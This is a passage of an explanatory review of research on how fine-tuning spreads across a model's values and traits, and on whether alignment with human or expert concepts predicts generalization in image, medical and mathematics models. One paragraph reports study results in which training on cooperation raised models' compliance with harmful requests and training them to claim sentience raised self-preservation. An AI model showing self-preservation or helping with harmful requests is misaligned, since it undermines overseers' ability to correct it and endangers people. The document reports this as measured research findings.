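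The second experiment gives some reason to suspect a template. Averaged by method, the published results show that same-method training had an advantage of 24.7 points on pigeonhole problems but only 3.7 on problems with complements. Pigeonhole problems often ask how many items we must choose to guarantee a match, and the answer is often one more than the worst case. The word-overlap score gives little weight to phrases that recur throughout a data set, so it could miss this kind of similarity. But someone who has learned to find the worst case and add one has learned much of the pigeonhole principle, so there is no sharp line between learning a template and learning the method.

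Four of the five models also got almost no answers right before training (0% to 4% in the first experiment), so some of their improvement probably came from learning how to present a solution. Both kinds of training could teach that, so it could explain the difference between their results only if the right presentation depends on the method.

Qwen, which started at 28% to 45%, was different. In the second experiment, about three quarters of its gap came from the harm done by same-topic training. We would expect this if Qwen had learned to apply the wrong method to familiar subject matter, as the novice does with inclined planes. But training on these solutions might also reduce Qwen's accuracy on any problem that needs another method, whatever its topic. A comparison with training on problems that share neither the test's topic nor its method would help separate these explanations.

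### Sixty-six values

Companies also train models to have values, such as honesty, and want to know what else this training changes. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, using 66 values from Anthropic's document describing how its model Claude should behave. The values include giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding unnecessary padding, and discouraging excessive reliance on AI.

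The researchers started from four base models, two from Olmo 3 and two from Qwen3, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They trained a separate copy for each value, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated 5,000 example responses that expressed the value. In direct preference optimization, it learned from 4,000 pairs of responses to favor the one that fit the value better. Only 49 values had enough preference data, so the main comparison uses models trained on each of those 49 values and tested on all 66.

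The tests were 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Another model scored how well each response fit a given value. If a is the average score for a value before training and a′ the score after training on some other value, the generalization score is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises

G = (a′ − a) / a if it falls

Suppose a model scores 0.60 on giving honest feedback. If training it to resist agreeing with a crowd raises this score to 0.70, G = 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, so the training closed a quarter of the gap between the original score and the maximum of 1. If the score instead falls to 0.45, G = −0.15/0.60 = −0.25, so the model lost a quarter of its original score.

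Liu and colleagues then asked whether the similarity of two values, measured before this training, predicts how far training on one spreads to the other. One measure compared sentence embeddings of the values' written descriptions. Others used the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. For each value, the researchers averaged the activations for responses that supported it and subtracted the average for responses that opposed it. They call the result a persona vector, and they measured the similarity of two values as the cosine between their persona vectors.

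Similarity between value descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the generalization scores, while the best measures based on activations reached 0.45. Embedding examples of behavior instead of descriptions also greatly improved prediction, even with the same embedding model. The descriptions therefore predicted poorly partly because they contain too little information about what a model with the value would do.

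A correlation of 0.45 leaves about 80% of the variance in transfer unexplained. The reported ceiling of 0.89 reflects the fact that a cosine is the same in both directions while transfer can differ, so it isn't a noise ceiling like the one described earlier. If training on honesty raises tact by 0.3 and training on tact lowers honesty by 0.1, no single similarity can match both numbers. Because the ceiling is high, this asymmetry accounts for only a small part of the variance that the activations don't explain.

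### What this means for written taxonomies of values

The 0.05 figure is a reason not to assume that values with similar descriptions will change together. No people sorted the 66 values, so it doesn't show that human ideas about values are useless. The descriptions were also single phrases of roughly 10 to 25 words, all in the same form, so they gave the embedding model little information.

Liu and colleagues also compared whole taxonomies. They grouped 266 values by the similarity of their persona vectors in a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, which gave four categories: attunement to people, rigor, stewardship of society, and integrity. They then tested whether values in the same category had more similar effects when used in training than values in random categories of the same sizes. The model-derived categories scored 2.6 standard deviations above chance. *Values in the Wild*, an earlier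 taxonomy based on descriptions, scored 0.95, and *LitmusValues*, whose 16 categories draw on theories of human values, scored 1.6. Categories grounded in human theory therefore contained some information about transfer.

The new taxonomy isn't very stable. When the researchers rebuilt it from a smaller Qwen model, the similarities between values were much the same (a correlation of 0.82), but the categories matched only weakly (an adjusted Rand index of 0.24). Small differences in similarity can put many values in different categories, so a company that wants to predict side effects would do better to use the similarities than the categories.

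A model may also keep to its values more firmly when they are similar to each other. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 64 different sets of six values and defined a set's coherence as the average cosine between its values. They then added to the conversation a reply that violated the values, as if the model had written it, followed by a user's request to hear more. Models trained on more coherent sets returned to their values more often (a correlation of 0.43). Coherence based on written descriptions had no clear relationship with how often models returned to their values (0.12).

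The sets also differed in how much they repeated the same behavior. With six similar values, a model gets 12,000 examples of much the same behavior, while with six unrelated ones it gets 2,000 examples of each. The greater robustness may come from this repetition. If so, persona vectors would be a useful way to detect overlap, but the geometry wouldn't cause the robustness.

### Other explanations for the correlation

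Researchers who compare models' representations have to choose a layer, and one layer can show a correlation by chance. Liu and colleagues chose the layer where adding the persona vector changed the model's behavior most in tests. The similarities between values were nearly the same at most other layers, with an average correlation above 0.9, so the choice probably made little difference.

A more serious problem is that many preference pairs were relevant to several values, although Liu and colleagues assigned each pair to only one. Responses that differ in honesty, for example, often differ in tact or caution too. A model trained on "honesty" might therefore have been trained directly on related values, which would look like spread. Persona vectors computed from similar examples could pick up the same overlap. When the researchers computed the vectors from the actual preference pairs, the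 predictions improved only slightly, and another activation-based method did worse. This makes simple overlap a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

The pattern of transfer is also largely the same from model to model. Under the same training method, the generalization scores for any two of the four models had a correlation of about 0.9. Changing the method mattered more, as scores from the two methods had correlations of only 0.60 to 0.69 within a single model. Results from another model therefore predict where training will spread in a new model much better than the new model's own similarities do. The patterns could match because the models group values alike, as their similarities also had an average correlation of 0.84, or because the models all trained on the same examples.

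Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested several such predictors on 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism and self-preservation. They trained three models on 50 examples of each trait and measured the effect on the other traits. The table shows how well each predictor's forecasts correlated with the measured effects.

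| Forecast based on | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| The average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own predictions | 0.24 |
| The effect in the reverse direction | 0.18 |

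The second row is the strongest evidence against a simple account based on similarity, because its forecast ignores which trait the training targeted. Hunter and colleagues found that whatever they trained Qwen3.5 9B on, it tended to become more like the base model its developers had made it from, an effect they call drift. Training on neutral examples produced a smaller version of the same shift. If some of the spread in the study of 66 values is also drift, similarity between pairs of values can't explain that part, and a fair test would measure how much similarity adds after accounting for drift.

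The examples also carry traits of the model that wrote them. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary answers from other models. Answers from Qwen3 8B moved it strongly toward that model's traits (a correlation of 0.90), while answers from a larger Nemotron model had no clear effect. One Qwen model wrote all the example responses for the study of 66 values, so different values could appear to have similar effects.

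Designers would want to know about some of this spread in advance. Training models to cooperate raised their willingness to help with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations on average and lowered their agreeableness by 0.52. Human psychology would predict the opposite. Training them to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10. Drift probably explains part of the increase in harmful compliance, because training Qwen3.5 9B on other traits also raised its compliance with harmful requests, by 0.56 on average.

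### Changing what a model treats as alike

A stronger test is to alter a model's representations and see whether transfer changes. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) explains that correlations can't replace this test because a model can carry out the same computation after its representations rotate, and a stable direction may play no causal role.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, made this kind of change in an artificial world. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so its location had to be inferred from these statements. The models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data. The researchers then trained each model on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that connect cities.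 Each training question used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test questions mixed the two.

All 278 models learned the original statements about equally well, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. To test whether their representations caused the difference, Yang and Park gave some models the true coordinates of each city. Accuracy rose from 17% to 90%. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong location, accuracy stayed at 17%. The improvement therefore required the correct arrangement of the cities, not just a distinct marker for each.

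They also trained two models that generalized poorly to match the internal states of one that generalized well, then taught them the angle task while keeping the states close. Accuracy on mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. Training a poor model to imitate the better one's outputs left accuracy at about 7%, although the two models' predictions became more alike. Two models can therefore behave almost identically on familiar material and still differ in how they generalize from new training.

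Copying could even connect groups that had never appeared together in a model's training data. Some models trained on data with no statements linking the Americas to the rest of the world, and they formed two separate maps. Later training on the missing links didn't join the maps well enough to help with the angle task, but copying the representations of a model with a single map did help.

The researchers repeated part of the experiment with small Pythia language models, using questions that combine two facts about invented people, cities and countries. Copying a better model's representations raised a 160-million-parameter model's accuracy from 22% to 40%, while holding the model close to its own original representations raised it to only 26%. Copying worked from deep layers but not from early ones, so the choice of layer matters more here than it did for the similarities between values.

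These experiments show that representations can determine where learning spreads, at least in small models, but they don't show that a standard similarity score will predict it. Yang and Park found that simple summaries of a model's geometry barely correlated with how well it generalized, and they couldn't identify which property made some representations better. Copying representations also changes much more than which cities the model treats as similar.

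*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) examined 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks, such as judging sentiment and translating. Training on one task tended to harm the other more when the two shared more internal components. Freezing the shared components during training prevented part of this harm, so they were at least partly responsible for it.

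None of these interventions changed how a model groups values or mathematical methods. To test the explanation for the 66 values directly, researchers could make a model's representations of two values more similar without training on examples of either, then train on one and check whether the other changes more than it does without this step. They would also need a control that changes the representations by the same amount but leaves the two values as similar as before, because any change to the representations might cause drift.

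## Whether mismatch with human concepts predicts failure

Researchers have tested whether a mismatch with human concepts predicts failure mostly on image models, because large collections of human similarity judgments already exist for pictures. Some studies compare many models and check whether those whose groupings are closer to people's make fewer mistakes. Others train a model to group things more as people do and measure what else changes.

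### Why shared concepts should help

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) make the theoretical argument in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*. They imagine a 16th-century alchemist watching a modern chemist demonstrate a reaction. Both know the materials well, but they think of them so differently that the alchemist learns little from a few examples.

To make this precise, suppose that Alice can see a new object and Bob can't. Both know n other objects, and Alice describes the new one only by answering questions such as "Is it more like a cat than a truck?" Bob interprets each answer using Bob's own sense of similarity. If the two agree about similarity, Bob needs on the order of d log n answers to locate the object in a space of d dimensions. If they disagree on a fraction ε of such comparisons, each answer carries only C bits of information:

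C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

Bob then needs 1/C times as many answers.

| Comparisons on which they disagree | Answers needed, relative to full agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.9 |
| 30% | 8.4 |
| 50% | no number is enough |
| 70% | 8.4 |
| 90% | 1.9 |

The last two rows assume that Bob knows most answers are backwards and reverses them all. Labels such as "this is a cat" can also be converted into comparisons of this kind, so Sucholutsky and Griffiths predicted a U-shaped relationship. Models whose similarities are very close to or very far from people's should learn a new category from a few labeled examples, and models in between should need more.

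### 491 image models

They tested this on 491 models trained on ImageNet, which contains more than a million labeled photographs. They measured how closely each model's similarities matched more than 425,000 human judgments, then gave the models between 1 and 80 labeled examples of each of 100 new categories. They also used three sets of difficult pictures: natural photographs that fool most models (ImageNet-A), renditions such as paintings and toys (ImageNet-R), and black-and-white sketches. The table shows the average accuracy of the five models that matched human judgments most closely, the five nearest the average match, and the five that matched least closely.

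| | Closest to people | Average | Furthest from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These gaps overstate the link, because groups of five models can differ in many other ways. Across all the models, Sucholutsky and Griffiths correlated accuracy on the difficult sets with how far a model's alignment was from the average in either direction, adjusting for accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The correlations were between 0.17 and 0.24, so alignment explained 3% to 6% of the remaining variance. It explained more, about 20%, when predicting how well models learned from a single example. The link was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures people had judged.

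The theory probably doesn't explain the U shape in these data. It predicts the worst performance when a model disagrees with people on half of all comparisons, which is the rate we would expect if the model's similarities were unrelated to people's. A model could be on the far side of the U only if it tended to reverse human similarities, treating a cat as more like a truck than like a dog. Later work on seven well-known image models, using some of the same human judgments, found only positive correlations with people, the lowest being 0.09. If the 491 models had a similar range of correlations, the ones furthest from people were near the bottom of the theoretical curve and should have done worst. Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured distance from the average model, not from 50% disagreement, so their test couldn't reveal this.

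A model's family may explain the pattern better. All the models in the BEiT family had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, while nearly all those in the MobileNet family had low to medium alignment and learned poorly. Related models aren't independent evidence, so the 491 models amount to far fewer separate tests.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that closeness to human representations is often sufficient, but not necessary, for robustness and for learning from little data. The claim that it is not necessary is easier to defend, since a few good models with unusual similarities are enough to support it. The block problems show how such models are possible. Researchers test learning from few examples by training a small classifier on a model's representations, and that classifier can give more weight to a dimension that barely affects overall similarity.

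The evidence that closeness to human concepts is sufficient is weaker. Training on more pictures improved both alignment and learning from few examples, and so did training a model to imitate another model. Adjusting for ordinary accuracy might not remove the effect of either. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also expect exceptions in fields such as protein folding, where models need to match physical laws and may not benefit from human intuitions about similarity.

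### Attacks on images and responses in the brain

A model can handle unusual photographs and still fail when someone deliberately alters a picture to fool it. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tested 118 image models against such attacks. The attacks changed each color value by at most a quarter, a half or one step on the 255-step scale from dark to bright, which is too little for people to see. The paper compared the results with 106 benchmarks of how closely a model resembles human or animal vision, or how well it does on difficult images.

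Average agreement with human behavior explained only 7% of the variance in accuracy under the weakest attack, and had no significant relationship with accuracy under the stronger ones. Many individual behavioral benchmarks correlated negatively with accuracy under those stronger attacks. Average agreement with recordings from the visual cortex explained up to 13% of the variance. Some of the best predictors measured whether a model recognizes objects by shape or by texture, although a few of the 106 benchmarks would look predictive by chance.

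The study combined several kinds of attack so that a model that resists only one would not appear robust. But it reports simple correlations, without adjusting for accuracy on unaltered pictures. A very weak attack leaves many answers unchanged, so the small positive result for human behavior might only mean that more accurate models score higher on both measures. Shape and texture may matter because they describe which evidence a model uses, whereas an average over many benchmarks mixes relevant similarities with irrelevant ones.

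In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for a property that could explain why better models resemble both one another and the brain. They studied local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which similar items differ. Doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbors within that distance on a line, quadruples it on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by 2ᵐ in m dimensions.

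Models with a lower local dimension had higher ImageNet accuracy, and their representations better predicted brain scans of people looking at the same pictures. Yu and colleagues checked that this didn't depend on the number of values in a representation, the number of pictures, the size of the neighborhood or the formula for estimating dimension. The link was somewhat weaker but still held when they combined four types of model.

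But larger models had a lower dimension (a correlation of −0.76 with the logarithm of their size), were more accurate, and predicted the brain better. More training data had the same effects. Low dimension could therefore be another result of scale rather than the reason models generalize.

The study also bears only indirectly on concepts. Yu and colleagues predicted the brain scans with a regression that could weight each dimension of a model's representations however worked best. As with the reweighted block problems, a good fit shows that a model encodes relevant information, not that it groups things as people do. They measured generalization by accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so the study doesn't test brittleness.

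### Teaching image models to group as people do

Existing models differ in too many other ways for comparisons between them to isolate the effect of a mismatch with human concepts. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which *Nature* published in November 2025, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues changed how models group things and measured the effect. Lampinen and Greff gave an example of this mismatch the same month in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (2025). Shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people say the starfish is the odd one out, but most image models choose the cat because they rely more on features such as background color and texture.

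The obvious solution is to train models on the human answers in the THINGS collection. But those answers cover only 1,854 pictures, and when Muttenthaler and colleagues tried this, the models overfitted. Their ability to recognize ImageNet categories from one example usually fell below where it had started. The method that worked, called AligNet, has four steps:

1. Make a teacher. Take a strong image model, SigLIP-So400m, and leave its weights alone. Learn a transformation of its representations, from x to Wx + b, so that the new similarities predict people's answers and how divided people would be. A penalty keeps W close to a simple rescaling, so that the model doesn't lose its fine distinctions. This raised the teacher's agreement with people from 44% to 62%, with a noise ceiling of 67%.
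2. Sort pictures into clusters. Calculate the teacher's representations of about 1.3 million ImageNet pictures and group them with k-means.
3. Make triplets. Choose two pictures from one cluster and a third from another, 10 million times, and record how likely the teacher considers each pair to be the most similar.
4. Train other models, the students, to give the same probabilities. This is called distillation. Another penalty keeps each student's weights near their original values.

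For one triplet, the student's error is

error = Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair, q is the student's, and the sum covers the three pairs. Suppose that the teacher gives fox and cat a probability of 0.8 and each other pair 0.1. A student that gives fox and cat 0.2, fox and starfish 0.7, and cat and starfish 0.1 has an error of 0.91. If training raises its probability for fox and cat to 0.7 and lowers the one for fox and starfish to 0.2, the error falls to 0.04.

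To check the result, the researchers collected a new set of judgments called Levels from 473 people. Some triplets contained three very different things, some contained three pictures from one category, and others contained two pictures from one category and one from another. On the triplets of very different things, the student models matched the majority's answer 35% to 57% of the time before training and 66% to 69% afterward. Guessing would give 33%. One person agreed with the rest 62% of the time, but the models could exceed this because an individual's answers vary more than a majority's.

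The original models differed from people mainly on these broad comparisons. The largest ordinary classifier, ViT-L, scored 35% on them but 94% on triplets with two pictures from the same category. It was trained to tell categories apart, which doesn't require placing a lizard closer to a dog than to a plant.

Models with the new grouping also mostly performed better on other tests. When student models learned categories from one labeled picture per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and test. All the models improved on BREEDS, which teaches a model the category "dog" from some breeds and tests it on others. On ImageNet-A, gains were as large as 9.5 percentage points. But two SigLIP models became slightly worse at recognizing corrupted pictures and artistic renditions, and the newer SigLIP 2 gained little or nothing on these harder variants of ImageNet.

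### Was it the human judgments?

These gains could come from human structure, but AligNet also gave the students extra training and a stronger model to imitate. To separate these effects, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a version of the teacher that had not been adjusted to human judgments. The table shows agreement with people on the broad Levels comparisons.

| Student | Before training | Ordinary teacher | Human-aligned teacher |
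|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40% | 59% | 67% |
| ViT-B | 36% | 56% | 68% |
| ViT-L | 35% | 58% | 69% |
| CapPa | 43% | 54% | 66% |
| SigLIP | 47% | 52% | 68% |
| DINOv1 | 52% | 56% | 66% |
| DINOv2 | 57% | 49% | 69% |

The human judgments greatly changed how models grouped things but had only a small effect on learning from one example. Students of the human-aligned teacher did better than students of the ordinary one in 80 of 110 combinations of model and test. The difference was statistically significant but much smaller than the overall gain from AligNet, most of which Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute to the teacher and the distillation method. Results were also consistently worse with random triplets.

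Another control suggests that human-like grouping is not sufficient for accurate classification. The researchers trained a model with random starting weights on the AligNet triplets alone. It agreed with people's odd-one-out choices in THINGS almost as often as the other student models did. But given one example per category, it reached only about 27% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size, because it had learned little of the detail needed to tell similar things apart.

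The same model did nearly as well as the others on two of the four BREEDS tests, so human-like grouping may matter more there. Results from the three ordinary classifiers also suggest this. Before training, ViT-S was the best of them on BREEDS and ViT-L the worst, and they ranked in the same order on broad Levels comparisons. After training, both orders were reversed. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but we would expect this pattern if broad grouping helps a model recognize an unfamiliar breed as a dog.

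The comparison between teachers covers only learning from one example, so it doesn't show how much human judgments contributed to the gains on BREEDS and ImageNet-A. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that the teacher itself improved on BREEDS after training on AligNet, which suggests that the gains don't come only from imitating a stronger model. But BREEDS consists of ImageNet pictures, so training on AligNet probably exposed the models to unlabeled examples of the breeds they were later tested on. That exposure can't explain the gains of the ordinary classifiers, which had already trained on those pictures with labels.

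The right answers in BREEDS are also human categories, so a model has an advantage if it groups poodles with Dalmatians because people call both dogs. Grouping things as people do is useful in a program that sorts people's photographs. BREEDS is weaker evidence about tasks in which nature or logic determines the right answer, such as predicting a drug's effects or proving a theorem.

A more recent experiment has a similar problem with controls. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3-VL models, which handle both pictures and text, to predict and explain which of three items people choose as the odd one out. For each triplet, they estimated which of 66 features, such as being made of metal, had most influenced people's choices, and had a language model write an explanation based on that feature. Scores on MMMU, a test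 with questions about images, rose by 3 to 4 points, while scores on MMBench, another such test, fell by up to 3.6. About three quarters of the training examples were ordinary image tasks, and the researchers compared the trained models with the original ones, so the ordinary examples could account for some or all of the gain on MMMU.

### Adding a disease hierarchy

Nearly all the judgments in these image studies came from ordinary people looking at everyday things, so the studies don't show whether matching an expert's taxonomy helps. *KEEP* (Elhussein, Meddeb and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial test in medicine. It combined an official hierarchy of diseases with two sets of records, covering about 500,000 people in the UK and more than 200,000 hospital patients.

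Their method first gives each disease a list of numbers w⁰ based on its position in the hierarchy, so that the two main types of diabetes start close together. It then adjusts the lists to reflect which diseases occur in the same patients, while minimizing

error in predicting co-occurrence + λ Σ ‖w − w⁰‖²

The second term penalizes moving a disease away from its starting position. A rare disease has little effect on the first term, so it stays near its relatives in the hierarchy, while a common one can move further if the records support the move. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

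Elhussein and colleagues then trained the same small prediction program on each set of representations. The table shows scores for five of the eight predictions. Each score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a program finds most of the true cases with few false alarms.

| | Guessing | Hierarchy only | Records only | Both (KEEP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any complication of diabetes | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
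| Diabetic blood vessel disease | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Heart attack in angina patients | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Acute failure in kidney patients | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

KEEP had the best average rank of 11 methods, at 1.6, compared with 4.0 for the hierarchy alone and 5.2 for the records alone. The methods predicted what happened to patients, so the hierarchy doesn't contain the answers, whereas some tests of SMI used the same classification that is built into it. Adding expert structure to co-occurrence seems to improve predictions, although most of the gains are small.

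Closer agreement with the hierarchy didn't always improve a model's rank, however. When Elhussein and colleagues added a disease's broader categories to the text they gave BioGPT, a medical language model, the correlation between its similarities and the hierarchy rose from 0.48 to 0.67, but its average rank worsened from 4.1 to 5.9. By our calculation from the published figures for all 11 methods, agreement with the hierarchy correlated with better ranks at 0.47, while agreement with co-occurrence in the records correlated at 0.73. Both correlations are imprecise because there are so few methods, and some methods had the advantage of training on those records.

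KEEP also doesn't test whether expert structure prevents brittleness, since its predictions are for patients from the same sources as the training records. A harder test would use records from a hospital with different patients and diagnostic habits. The hierarchy should help most there, because the relationship between two forms of diabetes doesn't change from one hospital to the next, while which illnesses occur together in a patient might.

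### Reworded mathematics problems

In mathematics, by contrast, researchers have measured brittleness carefully, but not alongside grouping. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) presents five new versions of each of the 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam Competition, a difficult contest for undergraduates. Four only rename the variables, for example by calling a volume "surfacearea". The fifth changes the situation and the answer but keeps the plan of the proof.

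One problem asks for the best proportions of a buoy that includes two cones. The rewritten version has only one cone, which is shorter. Both solutions involve writing the surface area and volume in terms of height and radius, eliminating one variable, and differentiating to find the best ratio.

All 18 models that Hao and colleagues tested lost accuracy on every kind of new version, with the largest losses on rewritten problems. Stronger models had the same gap. We would expect this if the models recognized problems by their setting and failed to identify an old method that still applied.

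The rewritten problems may also be harder. The best ratio for the original buoy is (2/5)√5, or about 0.89. For the new one, it is the solution of a cubic equation, about 1.55. A student who recognized the method at once could still make more mistakes with the cubic. Some models may also have memorized published solutions to the originals, which would make the gap larger than the loss caused by the change itself.

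Recognizing the method doesn't seem to be the models' only difficulty. Hao and colleagues gave models the beginning of an expert's solution to problems the models had failed. This helped considerably with renamed problems but only a little with rewritten ones. If the models had only failed to identify the type of problem, the start of the solution should have helped more. Recognizing a structure and applying it are separate skills, as they are for people learning to control simulated systems.

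Hao and colleagues didn't ask models which problems were alike or compare the models' representations, so the results don't show whether the models that grouped an original problem with its rewritten version were the ones that solved both.

### The open problems AI has solved

The strongest counterexample to the claim that mismatch predicts failure comes from mathematics, where AI systems settled major open problems in 2026. Nobody first had to show that these systems organize mathematics as mathematicians do. Open problems are a hard test of generalization because there is no solution to copy. If a model needed mathematicians' concepts to work beyond familiar cases, its developers would have had to produce those concepts in it, deliberately or by accident.

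AI systems that solve hard mathematics problems may have learned, by accident, to group concepts much as mathematicians do. A system has to recognize which methods apply to find a proof, and it could have learned such groupings from mathematical writing. Its success would then be consistent with the claim that mismatch predicts failure. If its groupings turned out to be very different, the claim would be false for some of the hardest work in mathematics. We can't tell which is true from the solved problems, because success doesn't show how a model organizes what it knows. The small orbit model, for example, predicted planets' positions almost perfectly but didn't generalize as Newton's law would suggest.

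Solving a problem is also weak evidence of reliability. A system can try many approaches and use a proof checker to reject the failures, so one success in a thousand attempts may be enough. A physician or an engineer who asks a model one question needs the first answer to be right. The 2026 results are therefore strong evidence that models with unproven concepts can do original work, but weaker evidence about how often such models make avoidable mistakes.

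### A direct test

A direct test would check whether the problems a model groups differently from experts are the ones it gets wrong when their setting changes. Introductory mechanics would be a good subject because physicists largely agree about it. Researchers would need several hundred problems in which the objects mentioned don't reveal which principle applies. They would write new versions of each problem, changing the wording or setting but not the solution method, and have physicists check that the new versions are no harder.

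Physicists, students and models would then pick the odd one out in many triplets of the original problems. The mismatch for problem i and model k could be

Mᵢₖ = physicists' agreement with one another − the model's agreement with physicists

calculated over the triplets that contain problem i. If a physicist matches the majority of the others on 85% of these triplets and the model matches it on 60%, the mismatch is 0.25. Subtracting from the physicists' own agreement avoids blaming the model for problems on which experts are divided. The researchers should calculate M separately from the model's representations, from its answers, and from how it extends new information, because only one of these may predict errors.

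Next, they would find the problems that each model reliably solves in their original form and record how often it fails on the new versions. This would separate brittleness from being unable to do the physics.

A test of whether mismatch predicts failure would have to account for problem difficulty. Suppose a model misgroups 20 of 100 easy problems and 80 of 100 hard ones. It fails on new versions of 10% of the easy problems and 50% of the hard ones, regardless of how it grouped them. It will then fail on new versions of 42 of the 100 problems it misgrouped and 18 of the 100 it grouped correctly. Mismatch seems to more than double the failure rate, although it has no effect in this example.

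Testing many models on the same problems makes it possible to remove this effect:

log odds of failure = aₖ + dᵢ + b Mᵢₖ + c Sᵢₖ

Here aₖ reflects how often model k fails in general, dᵢ how hard the new versions of problem i are for all models, and Sᵢₖ is the model's accuracy on the original problem. The coefficient b then shows whether a model that misgroups a problem more than other models also fails on it more. If b is close to zero, mismatch adds little to what accuracy and difficulty already predict.

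The researchers should estimate b from some kinds of change, such as new objects, and use it to predict errors under other kinds, such as a new format. They should also check whether disagreement with students predicts errors just as well as disagreement with physicists does. If so, the expert grouping has no special importance.

The test wouldn't have to be very large. If 500 problems were split evenly between high and low mismatch, and one model failed on 25% of the high-mismatch problems and 15% of the low-mismatch ones, the estimated difference would be 10 percentage points, give or take 7. Adjusting for difficulty would require more problems or more models.

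Even a clearly positive b could have another explanation. A model that has never properly learned conservation of energy will misgroup energy problems and fail to solve them. Hardiman and colleagues' study of students has the same weakness.

The last step would therefore be to change how the model groups problems. One copy would learn to match the physicists' judgments of which problems are similar, and another would learn a scrambled version of those judgments. Both would train on the same problems for the same amount of time, without seeing any solutions. If mismatch causes failure, the first copy should make fewer errors on new versions of problems outside this training, and improve most where its grouping changed most. If its grouping moved toward the physicists' but its errors stayed the same, the original mismatch was either harmless or a result of missing knowledge.
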